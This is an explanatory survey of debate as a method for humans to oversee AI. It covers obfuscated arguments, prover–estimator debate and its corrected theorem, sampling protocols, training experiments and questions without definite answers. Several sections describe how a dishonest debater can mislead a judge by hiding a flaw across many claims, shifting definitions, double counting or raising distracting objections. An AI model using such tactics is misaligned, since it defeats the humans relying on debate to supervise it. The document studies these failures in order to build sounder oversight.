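Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but still only one of them is false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

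The debater picks a smaller claim that an honest debater might also make. The claim should probably be true if her answer is right, have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong, and be substantial enough to support her answer if nobody refutes it. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that she may treat as established.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this tactic worked for every physics question they studied. They published examples of the arguments but no win rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments show that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments in natural language, but not how often those arguments would mislead judges or whether the tactic works as well outside physics.

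A judge can't reliably recognize these arguments by their length and complexity, because honest arguments can be just as long and complex. In the honest examples that Barnes and Christiano published, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

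The judge can't reliably tell a long, correct argument from an obfuscated one. An honest Bob will say that the obfuscated argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can say the same about the correct one. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the correct argument and almost certainly correct in the obfuscated one. A judge who accepts long arguments that nobody has refuted therefore gives up soundness, and one who rejects them gives up completeness.

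An honest Bob could start a second debate about whether he should be able to find a flaw in an argument like Alice's. This would help when he can explain his suspicion. But an experienced physicist may distrust an argument simply because that approach tends to get messy, and it is hard to present years of solving problems to a judge as checkable steps.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that arguments remain trustworthy only if they are small enough that random checks would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless they have many flaws. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

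Obfuscation may be less common than this suggests. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post pointed out that the liar has to spread a small chance of error over many claims without contradicting herself, which may often be difficult. One of the two replied that mild cases are probably frequent but manageable. For example, if the task is to find the best apartment, Alice can present the best one she has found, knowing that a longer search might turn up a better one. Bob can defeat her by searching longer. Developers could detect such cases by giving each debater more computing power in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. This doesn't work for factoring, where Bob has nothing to show the judge unless his search finds a factor.

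Experiments with current models may not show how common the problem is. According to Irving, models' reasoning breaks down after a couple of turns when they argue back and forth, whereas people can debate for hours. He also expects the problem to affect other methods that use AI to help supervise AI, and said that it still has no good solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of the full human-checked computation.

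### Test questions with a hidden answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a remedy that lets Bob show that Alice can't answer the kind of question her argument depends on, so he doesn't have to find the flaw.

In the factoring debate, Bob picks two random primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because the primes are a trapdoor, a secret that makes a hard question easy for whoever holds it. If the copy fails to give the right answer, Bob may continue the debate on his own question, where he can prove the answer. If the copy answers correctly, he has to dispute a step of the original argument. If half of the intervals he chooses contain a factor, an Alice who can only guess will fail half of his tests, whereas his chance of finding the flaw in the original debate was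 close to zero.

The method requires that Bob can create a question together with its answer, and that Alice cannot distinguish his questions from those that come up in real debates. In a debate about contracts, for example, Bob might write a contract with a loophole that only he knows about. If his loopholes were cruder than real ones, Alice could pass every test and still be unable to answer the questions in her own argument.

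Some questions don't allow a trapdoor. Brown-Cohen and Irving's counterexample uses a hash function. Given a string x, the task is to find a string w so that the hash of the two together has a prescribed form, such as 80 leading zeros. Bitcoin miners solve puzzles of this type. To plant an answer, Bob would have to solve the puzzle himself, and the only known method is to try about 10²⁴ strings.

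The trapdoor becomes possible again if the question also specifies the desired hash y. Bob can then choose x and w at random, compute their hash and use the result as y. Brown-Cohen and Irving suspect that the trapdoor depends on this freedom to choose the output, but they could not turn the idea into a general rule.

They also considered restricting debates to families of questions that include each question's reverse, whose solutions are exactly the candidates that fail the original test. Bob could then pick a candidate at random and ask whichever version it solves. But the reverse can be much harder than the original. For example, a computer can easily determine whether a network contains a path of at most k steps between two points that visits no point twice, but determining whether it contains such a path of more than k steps is NP-hard. An honest Alice could therefore answer every question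 in her own argument and still fail Bob's test.

A commenter raised a simpler objection, which applies even where trapdoors exist. The fresh copy of Alice can truthfully answer "I don't know", because it doesn't know the factors of Bob's number. In the original debate, Alice might have chosen N herself and know its factors, so the copy's ignorance wouldn't show whether she knows them.

One author agreed that Bob would need an argument that the two questions are similarly difficult. Repeated answers of "I don't know" would then be evidence that Alice can't reliably answer the original question either. The authors did not know how to state this similarity in a form that was both precise and useful. They already had a protocol with better properties, prover–estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true and doesn't have to say which is false.

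## Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In an obfuscated argument, Bob knows that one of Alice's subclaims is false but loses because he can't say which. Prover–estimator debate doesn't require him to identify it. Alice, the prover, splits the claim as before. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

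### One round of the debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe each round in four steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and the next round begins.

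Bob's estimates for the new subclaims imply a probability for the claim they came from. The judge compares this probability with the one Bob gave for that claim a round earlier. Suppose he gave 20%, Alice said this was too low, and his new estimates imply 60%. Alice then gains 0.4 times the stake for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said "too high", she would have lost 0.4 times the stake, and if she had said "about right", she would have gained nothing. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true and compares that verdict with Bob's estimate.

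Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger when Bob assigns her answer a higher probability. An honest Alice therefore earns something even when Bob is also honest and gives her no errors to point out.

The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, which protects an honest Alice from a lying Bob. If her claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 5%, she follows the subclaim whose probability he misstates most. He can keep giving false numbers until the judge contradicts him, or start telling the truth and contradict his earlier numbers. Either way, the stake in the round where this happens outweighs anything she lost earlier.

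### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. If Bob had to name the false one, he would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Here he can instead give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains one point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" gives the same average. If she splits the chosen subclaim into 100 more, each has about a one in 10,000 chance of being false, and Bob can give that probability too.

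Bob only needs to give estimates that Alice cannot tell apart from the true answers, so he doesn't need to know those answers. To prove that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and Irving use a procedure that starts from arbitrary ones. It repeatedly finds a way Alice could tell the estimates from the true answers and adjusts the estimates to reduce that difference. After a limited number of corrections, no such way remains. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can use this procedure to train a real Bob. UK AISI points out that it also takes exponential time and suspects that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

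A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example, Alice could pick a subclaim she knows is true, say that 99% is too low, and gain a point every time. Irving replied that the model assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one AI model, and that it helps if Bob can see Alice's thoughts or context. He said Bob might have no defense against a stronger or very different model.

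### How much a small error can grow

Bob's defense against obfuscation also gives him a way to attack a correct argument. Suppose a true claim follows from 100 true subclaims and needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob gives each subclaim a 99% probability and adds that exactly one is false. Together, his answers imply that the main claim is certainly false, but each probability is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain little by correcting him.

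An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors in Bob's probabilities cause only a small error in the conclusion's probability. Let δ be the largest error in Bob's probability for any subclaim. An argument has stability ρ if the implied probability of the conclusion is never off by more than ρ · δ, even when all the errors occur together. A lower ρ is better. In the example above, ρ is 100, because an error of one percentage point on each subclaim can move the conclusion's probability by 100 percentage points.

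Suppose that a claim about a drug counts as true if more than half of 300 studies support it, and that 200 of them do. To deny the claim, Bob has to describe cases in which at least 50 of those 200 studies fail together. If he gives each study a probability δ of failing, the average number of failures is 200δ, so the probability of 50 or more failures is at most 200δ/50, or 4δ. The stability is therefore ρ = 4, the value that Li and colleagues calculate for any claim that two-thirds of the studies support. If Bob wants to give the claim a probability of 0%, he has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and Alice can challenge him on that study.

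ρ depends on the margin of support. If only 151 studies supported the claim, a single failure would overturn it and ρ would be 151. Li and colleagues also relate ρ to robustness, showing that if a computation's output stays the same when a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed, its ρ is at most 1/ε.

### The theorem and its correction

The 2025 preprint on prover–estimator debate states its main theorem in terms of Alice's total score, V. Let n be the length of the question, d the number of rounds and q the number of subclaims in each round. Leaving aside a small share of questions, the theorem has two parts:

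- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims in a stable argument, she can be honest and expect E[V] ≥ (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does. Here ε is the size of error that the argument can tolerate.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice's, some Bob keeps her average score down to E[V] ≤ P[Alice's answer is correct]/n + η. Up to a constant factor, this Bob is a circuit of q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η² gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy once.

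An Alice who always lies would thus average at most η, while an honest Alice would average about 1/n. A larger Bob can make η arbitrarily small.

The proof of soundness contains an error that shows up with only two subclaims. Suppose that exactly one of them is false and neither debater knows which. Bob has to convey that each is 50% likely and also that they can't both be true. In the 2025 protocol, he does this with conditional estimates:

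1. He gives the first subclaim 50%, and the protocol draws an answer for it at random with that probability.
2. He estimates the second subclaim on the assumption that the drawn answer is correct. If the draw came out "true", he says 0%, and if it came out "false", he says 100%.
3. Alice picks the second subclaim. She says "too low" if his number is 0% and "too high" if it is 100%.

Because the draw was random, Bob's number for the second subclaim is completely wrong half the time. Alice gains the full stake when it is wrong and loses nothing otherwise, so if she lies, she gains half the stake on average. According to the proof, she should gain almost nothing. Bob's estimates were as good as anyone's could be, but the protocol scored a conditional estimate as if it were unconditional.

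The 2025 definition of stability had a related weakness. It required the conclusion's error to be at most half the largest subclaim error, which is possible only if errors rarely coincide. If all 200 favorable drug studies have a 1% chance of failing together, the conclusion has at least a 1% chance of failing too. If errors can coincide, ρ can't be below 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims.

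A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects the main theorem. Li and colleagues describe the stability the theorem requires as equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity, an older measure from the study of query algorithms. That measure allows errors to coincide, as in the calculation for the drug studies.

### What the guarantee costs

With this kind of stability, if Bob's estimate for a claim is off by some amount, an honest Alice can count on his estimate for at least one subclaim being off by at least that amount divided by ρ. After d rounds, the error left for the judge to expose may have shrunk by a factor of ρᵈ.

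The most natural way to split a long computation is in half. Alice claims that a transcript of T steps is correct because both halves are. Each split has ρ = 2, and it takes log₂ T rounds to reach a single step. If Bob assigns a true claim a probability of 50%, Alice is sure to find an error of 25 percentage points in the first round, but by the last round the error may have shrunk to 1/(2T). For about a million steps (T = 2²⁰), her guaranteed payoff is one two-millionth of the final stake.

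Bob's estimates then have to be at least that precise, or Alice could gain as much by lying and exploiting his errors as she would by telling the truth. The size of the estimator grows with 1/η², where η is the amount Alice can still gain from his errors. Setting η to 1/(2T) gives 4T², or about four trillion for the million-step computation, before multiplying by the other terms in the bound. Splitting the computation in halves is therefore worse than not splitting it, as in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes out the whole transcript and the honest debater's work is proportional to T log T, or about 21 million.

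Recursion saves work only if ρᵈ is much smaller than the number of basic claims at the bottom of the argument. The table compares four kinds of argument.

| What each claim rests on | ρ | Rounds | Basic claims in total | ρᵈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of a transcript, both correct | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 subclaims, all true | 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99 subclaims, 50 of them true | 50 | 3 | 970,299 | 125,000 |
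| 300 subclaims, 200 of them true | 4 | 3 | 27,000,000 | 64 |

The saving is large only in the last row, where ρᵈ = 64 and the term for Bob's precision falls to about 16,000, even though the argument has 27 million basic claims.

The 2025 bound also has a 2^(2q) term, which cancels most of this reduction. The term appears because Bob has to track the probability of every possible combination of answers. For 300 subclaims, it is about 10¹⁸⁰. Arguments become stable by resting on many subclaims, but the term grows exponentially with their number. UK AISI attributes the term to the conditional form of the stability definition and lists finding a better definition among its open problems.

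### Correct arguments that depend on every step

The arguments in the first two rows of the table are delicate but not flawed, like a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She noted that a protocol can always achieve soundness by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated, and she did not think their protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

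The restriction fits Li and colleagues' distrust of fuzzy arguments that can be overturned by changing one judgment. Scientists already apply the same principle in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They often leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

This defense works well for a review of research on a drug or caffeine. It is weaker for a contract, where the sensitivity comes from the task itself and Alice could not remove it by arguing more cautiously.

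Even research reviews have steps that everything else depends on, and UK AISI expects most practical computations to include at least one. For example, Alice may have to interpret a vague question before she gives evidence, and a wrong interpretation would make all of her evidence irrelevant. The 2025 theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows which steps these are.

Only completeness depends on this requirement. If Alice has no stable argument, an honest Alice may score no higher than a dishonest one, so debate fails to produce a useful answer but doesn't reward a false one. The developers would also see the failure in her average score.

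Alice could try to make a delicate argument stable by adding evidence. In the theory, she does this with a method that von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. She replaces each human answer with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, and repeats this at each level of the argument. With nine pieces per vote and three levels, each original question needs 9³ = 729 pieces of evidence.

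The method fails if the evidence is not independent. Five drug studies that use the same hospital's records may all be wrong for the same reason, and asking a judge about each study separately would not reveal this. The asymmetry also disappears, because a false conclusion can look stable when most of the evidence is wrong in the same way. UK AISI warns that human judges' biases are also strongly correlated, both over time and between people.

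Alice also has to know the answers to all the extra questions. Irving explained in the comments that stability would be trivial without this requirement, since one could extend any problem to a polynomial over a finite field and treat the polynomial's values as independent evidence. That would bring back questions like the lawyer's opinion on a contract with x = 5, which no debater can answer.

Nobody knows how often real questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, also commenting on the post, suggested testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in that case.

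### Sampling a subclaim instead of estimating them all

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of arguments that doesn't need probability estimates. The debaters first agree on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim and says of each subclaim whether it is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers have to support her claim.
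2. Bob calculates ρ for these answers. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a person judges the one basic claim that remains.

Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total, ρ, and then draws subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ.

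Each of the 200 favorable drug studies gets a weight of 1/50 and the others get none, so the total is 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 50 of the 200 must be false, and Bob draws one of these at least a quarter of the time. He has to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies, but he doesn't have to assess any of them himself. Finding the weights is easy for a majority vote, but with a more complicated rule the number of sets to consider can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

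Over d rounds, the probability of catching a lie is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is at least one in 64, so 293 debates catch a lying Alice with at least 99% probability, while an honest Alice wins all of them. Each debate needs one human judgment, so checking an argument with 27 million basic claims takes 293 judgments.

Both guarantees are stronger than those of prover–estimator debate. They hold for each question separately, while the soundness guarantee of prover–estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, so Alice can lie successfully on some of them. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover–estimator debate the estimates that defeat a lying Alice depend on how she lies.

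The new protocol still assumes a judge who never errs. If the judge is independently wrong on 1% of basic claims, an honest Alice loses about three of the 293 debates, and a lying Alice may lose only about seven. A single loss then no longer proves that Alice lied, and it takes many more debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a lying one. The signal from a lie shrinks with ρᵈ while the judge's error rate stays the same, so the problem gets worse in deeper or more delicate arguments.

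Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the judge and an honest Bob together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries to human judgment. For 99% reliability with ρᵈ = 64, they need at least 63. The count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, so writing out the transcript does not avoid this bound. For a transcript split in halves, the minimum is close to T. The bound holds for each individual argument, provided its basic claims are all different questions, so Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal.

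The proof treats human judgment as a black box that gives information only through its answers, so progress on delicate arguments will have to come from something else the debaters know. Barnes had described one possibility in the comments. People who understand why a primality test works have mathematical concepts that quickly tell them whether a proposed step in the proof is correct, although the proof depends on every step. They have no similar concepts for telling which interval contains a factor. She hoped for a protocol that could distinguish these two cases, so that judges could trust some long, delicate arguments. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

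### An attempt to train the two roles

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover–estimator debate on questions about the long stories in QuALITY. They started both roles from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model and used larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, in place of the human judge at the end of each debate. They rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones and reaching correct answers.

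Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 training steps. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave a probability close to 50% every time, even though it had access to the story.

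Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not automatically produce behavior that models can learn, and they consider this mismatch structural rather than a matter of scale. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the trained prover remained almost identical to the model it started from and so never became the skilled opponent the theorems describe. The debates were also shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on a fixed set of coherent subclaims with reliable answers before a prover competes against it.

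## Questions without a definite answer

Every protocol fixes the language L, the set of questions whose right answer is yes, before the debaters say anything. In prover–estimator debate, Bob may give a claim a 60% chance of being true, but the claim is still either true or false. Lechner and colleagues describe the assumption in terms of preferences, with a function that encodes what people truly want and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. Li and colleagues motivate their 2026 protocol with tasks whose descriptions are "subjective or fuzzy", yet each question in the protocol has the answer 0 or 1.

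Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. This question may lack a definite answer for four reasons:

- "Residential street" is vague. A road with forty houses and a supermarket may or may not count.
- The answer depends on values. Slower traffic saves lives but costs drivers time, and residents weigh the two differently.
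- Some answers may be better than others without any of them being right. The council could also choose 25 miles per hour, or speed bumps.
- Nobody can check the outcome yet. The decision depends on how many people would die over the next ten years under each limit, and the city will observe only one of the two numbers.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear evaluation criteria, and crisp if experts reliably agree on the result, as they do when proving a theorem. People can still supervise a fuzzy task if they judge it well. Few could define exactly what a bus looks like, but they recognize one in a picture, so they can supervise a system that labels pictures. Supervision fails when human judgment of a fuzzy task is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge, and some of them will be fuzzy too. For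 example, debaters might agree on how many minutes the lower speed limit adds to a trip and still disagree about how much a minute is worth.

### A 55–45 split

The model with noisy judges comes closest to allowing for disagreement, since its oracle may answer yes 55% of the time. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues still require the program as a whole to answer yes with a probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, so their theorem does not cover programs that fall in between.

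A simple program for the council's question would ask one randomly chosen resident whether safer streets are worth longer trips. If 55% of residents would say yes, neither answer is right under the definition, because 55% falls between 1/3 and 2/3. That gap leaves room for errors in the debate. When the program gives an answer with probability just above 66.7%, the theorem guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning. The same drop of about 7 percentage points would turn 55% into 48% and reverse the majority.

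The condition applies to the program's output, so people may disagree about individual steps. In the caffeine review, a 55–45 split over whether one study is flawed does no harm if the conclusion rests on many studies.

A developer can also create a gap by rewriting the program. If it asks 21 residents and reports the majority, it says yes with probability of about 68%, and the theorem applies. But a shift of one percentage point in the residents' answers can now move that probability by up to 3.7 points. The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with the square of that factor, so a challenge takes about 14 times as many. With a 51–49 split, the program has to ask about 470 residents, and a challenge takes about 300 times as many answers as with the original program. If the residents are exactly tied, asking more of them doesn't create a gap.

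Rewriting the program also changes the question. The program now reports what most residents prefer, but a majority preference does not show that the other 45% are mistaken.

Li and colleagues' protocol excludes close calls in the evidence, much as the gap condition excludes close calls between people. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, Alice loses if she says so, because her argument is too sensitive to a single error. She can't honestly defend the opposite answer either, since she would have to misreport at least one paper.

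### The verdict of an imagined procedure

In these models, the correct answer is what a long procedure based on human judgment would output if someone carried it out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues refer to solutions that people could verify by "extremely extensive human reflection". Debate is a less laborious way to find out what such a procedure would output. How useful that output is depends on how the procedure relates to the original question.

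Suppose a supply contract lets either side withdraw after "reasonable notice", and the buyer gives 30 days. Whether that is enough depends largely on what a court would decide, so a debate that correctly predicted the decision would give the buyer most of what it needs to know. The gap condition still matters, because the model's answer is yes if 70% of the judges who might hear the case would accept 30 days, but it has no answer if only 60% would. At 60%, a good lawyer would tell the buyer that the case could go either way.

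In science, the procedure provides only evidence and can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have concluded that the aether existed, however long they reflected. By the model's definition, a debate that reached the same conclusion would have given the correct answer.

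When a question depends on values, the choice of procedure can decide the answer. Suppose both debaters agree that the lower speed limit would prevent two deaths and add 1.5 million hours of driving each year. Under one procedure, a prevented death is worth $10 million and an hour is worth $10. The benefit is $20 million and the cost is $15 million, so the city should lower the limit. Under another procedure, an hour is worth $15, which raises the cost to $22.5 million, so the city should keep the old limit. Debate could check either calculation perfectly, but the result would still depend on the value someone chose for an hour.

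The same can happen when the debaters choose a rule for combining subclaims, even if the choice involves no obvious question of values. Suppose 60 studies with 50 participants each find that caffeine helps, and 39 studies with 500 participants each find that it doesn't. The result favors caffeine by 60 to 39 if the debaters count studies, but goes against it by 19,500 to 3,000 if they count participants.

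Debaters could also argue about the procedure, because doubly-efficient debate lets Alice propose a plan and justify it. But under the formal definition, the answer is yes if at least one plan that people would accept leads to yes. If people would accept both $10 and $15 as reasonable values for an hour, Alice can justify a plan that favors the lower limit just as well as one that favors the old limit, so "Should the city lower the limit?" and "Should the city keep the limit?" would both get the answer yes. The rules could let Bob win by naming a better plan, but that works only if people can agree on which plan is better.

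Asking a conditional question is often more useful. On the agreed figures, the lower speed limit is worthwhile if an hour of driving is worth less than $13.33. This statement is either true or false, so debaters can argue about it, and the council can then decide what an hour is worth. The approach fails when an AI system has to act without consulting anyone, because someone must then have chosen the value in advance.

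### Winning by admitting ignorance

Irving and colleagues expected that debate would not settle every question, so they proposed that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge could weigh against every advantage of Alaska.

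They give a more formal example about a long board game in which the debaters may play at most 100 moves. Alice says that this is too few to determine who would win. Bob then tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her.

For the speed limit, the winning answer might be that residents are split. The debaters could define this as a share of yes answers between one third and two thirds, which a poll could measure. But this definition creates new borderline cases, because 66% counts as a split and 67% doesn't.

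Irving and colleagues also warn that a judge who accepts that nobody can ever be certain makes debate useless. Developers would notice if Alice admitted ignorance too often, but they might not notice if she failed to admit it when she should have and Bob could not show this.

Irving and colleagues were less confident about moral questions. In informal games, two people argued about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But the researchers accepted that someone could believe this result and still doubt that debate would talk people out of mistaken moral views. They also thought that the PSPACE argument might not apply if people cannot formalize the criteria they use to judge.

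They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether debates with more steps reduce the bias. This test can work even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, researchers could show judges the same résumé under two different names and ask whether to interview the candidate. Whatever the right decision is, it should not depend on the name.

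### Holding a debater to one meaning

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an earlier stage of the physics debates that exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments. A team at OpenAI ran these debates in 2019 and wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The team needed puzzles with one clearly right answer. But when the researchers tried to argue for wrong answers to several promising puzzles, they found reasonable cases for them and realized the puzzles were underspecified.

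Even with better puzzles, dishonest debaters could make ambiguous statements and decide later what they meant, partly because a claim and its supporting arguments had to fit into 250 characters. A variant of the prime-counting game shows why this works. There are six primes between 1 and 14 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice claims that there are seven, with four between 1 and 7 and three between 7 and 14. If Bob disputes the first number, she lists 2, 3, 5 and 7. If he disputes the second, she lists 7, 11 and 13. She has counted 7 twice, but the debate follows only one half of the range, so she never has to defend both lists.

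The team's remedy was cross-examination. The rules let Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved immediately after she stated her two numbers, which half the number 7 belongs to. The copy doesn't know which half Bob will dispute. Whichever half it picks, Bob disputes the count for the other. If it says both, it has admitted the double counting.

Bob may ask the same question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and quote whichever answer he likes. If he needs one particular answer and the copies choose between two at random, he gets it at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. This rule can also hurt an honest debater who makes mistakes. If each of her answers has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, at least one of ten answers will contain one 40% of the time.

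Cross-examination stops a debater from changing definitions, but it does not determine what the question meant. In the contract dispute, Alice could consistently define reasonable notice as the time a typical supplier needs to find another buyer, while Bob consistently defines it as the time this supplier needs. The OpenAI team later let debaters ask a person who did not see the debate to rule on the wording, but a contract has no such person unless the parties agree on one.

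The team also changed what the judge decides. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, the judge says whether a claim together with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone, and doesn't have to say whether the claim is true. If Alice calls the road by the supermarket residential and Bob objects that it carries 12,000 vehicles a day, the judge can find the objection helpful without deciding whether the road is residential.

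Comparisons suit questions whose answers are only better or worse, but they may not produce a best answer. Suppose a third of residents rank the possible limits 20, 25, 30, another third rank them 25, 30, 20, and the rest rank them 30, 20, 25. Two thirds then prefer 20 to 25, 25 to 30, and 30 to 20, though not the same two thirds each time. If the judge follows the majority, Bob can always name a limit that the judge prefers to Alice's.

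### When debate favors the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, replaced right and wrong answers with a distance from the truth. Their function τ(q, a, w) measures how far the answer a to the question q is from the truth in the world w, where 0 means exactly right. If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be with each choice. This allows for answers that are only better or worse, but τ is fixed before the debate, and the debate's designers can't change it. To apply the model to another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, somebody would first have to decide how to measure social benefit.

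They then analyzed a simple case called feature debate. A world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the question asks for a number f(w) between 0 and 1 that depends on those features. The debate works as follows:

1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns revealing features, N each. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge can check one.
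3. The judge, who knows how likely every possible world is, uses the revealed features to form a final estimate of f(w).
4. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins by the difference between the two distances.

If f depends on at most N features, the debate leads to the exact truth, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. With one more relevant feature, it can fail badly. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all ten of its clauses are, and the judge gives each clause a 50% chance of being acceptable. Alice defends a perfect contract but has time to discuss only nine clauses. Bob talks about something irrelevant. The judge's final estimate is 50%, although the correct answer is 100%.

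Kovařík and Carey describe two other ways for a debate to fail. On some questions, each new argument can reverse the judge's opinion, so the result depends on when the debate stops. On others, a dishonest debater can raise unlikely problems that take time to answer. Bob might say that the lower speed limit would ruin the bus timetable, and Alice would have to spend a turn explaining that the bus company has already prepared a new one.

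Debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor. The order of speaking doesn't matter, and both debaters do best to give the same answer. That answer can still be wrong if the debate is short. Suppose the judge starts with even odds. Alice has one argument that multiplies the odds in her favor by 4 and four that each double them, while Bob has two that each divide them by 3. If each debater may make two arguments, the odds end at 8 to 9, or 47% for Alice. If each may make up to five, they end at 64 to 9, or 88%. The short debate favors Bob because it has room for both of his arguments but only two of Alice's five.

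This version of the model assumes that the arguments are evidence about a hidden fact, but many arguments about the speed limit are not. If the lower limit would let children play outside more safely, that is part of what would make it good, rather than evidence of some further fact about whether it is good. To weigh that benefit against the disadvantages for drivers, the judge needs weights, and the model has no way to supply them.

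Developers can test for some of these failures without knowing the right answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If it is still swinging at the end, the debate has not settled the question. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether it matters who speaks last. If the speaking order moves the judge's final estimate between 30% and 70% under optimal play, every answer in that range is equally good for the debaters, and at least one of those answers is 20 or more percentage points from the truth. Passing this test proves little, however, because in the example of the ten clauses the estimate is 50% in either order and still 50 points too low.

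### Outcomes that nobody can check yet

Experiments on debate mostly rely on known answers to score the judges, as even the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues did.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes for tasks that nobody can currently check: tasks that a specialist can judge easily but other people can't, and finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in an AI system's training data. Both provide an answer that the judge doesn't have. They are less useful for questions of value, because a traffic engineer can estimate the number of deaths better than other residents but has no special authority on what an hour is worth.

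Forecasts eventually get an answer, but developers have to score them carefully. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the lower limit will reduce injuries next year. An honest debater says 70% and a dishonest one says 99%. If the judge waits a year and picks the debater whose number was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 70% of the time. The OpenAI team later addressed this with a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater the best average score for stating the true probability. Under one such rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what happened. The honest debater then averages −0.61 and the dishonest one −1.39.

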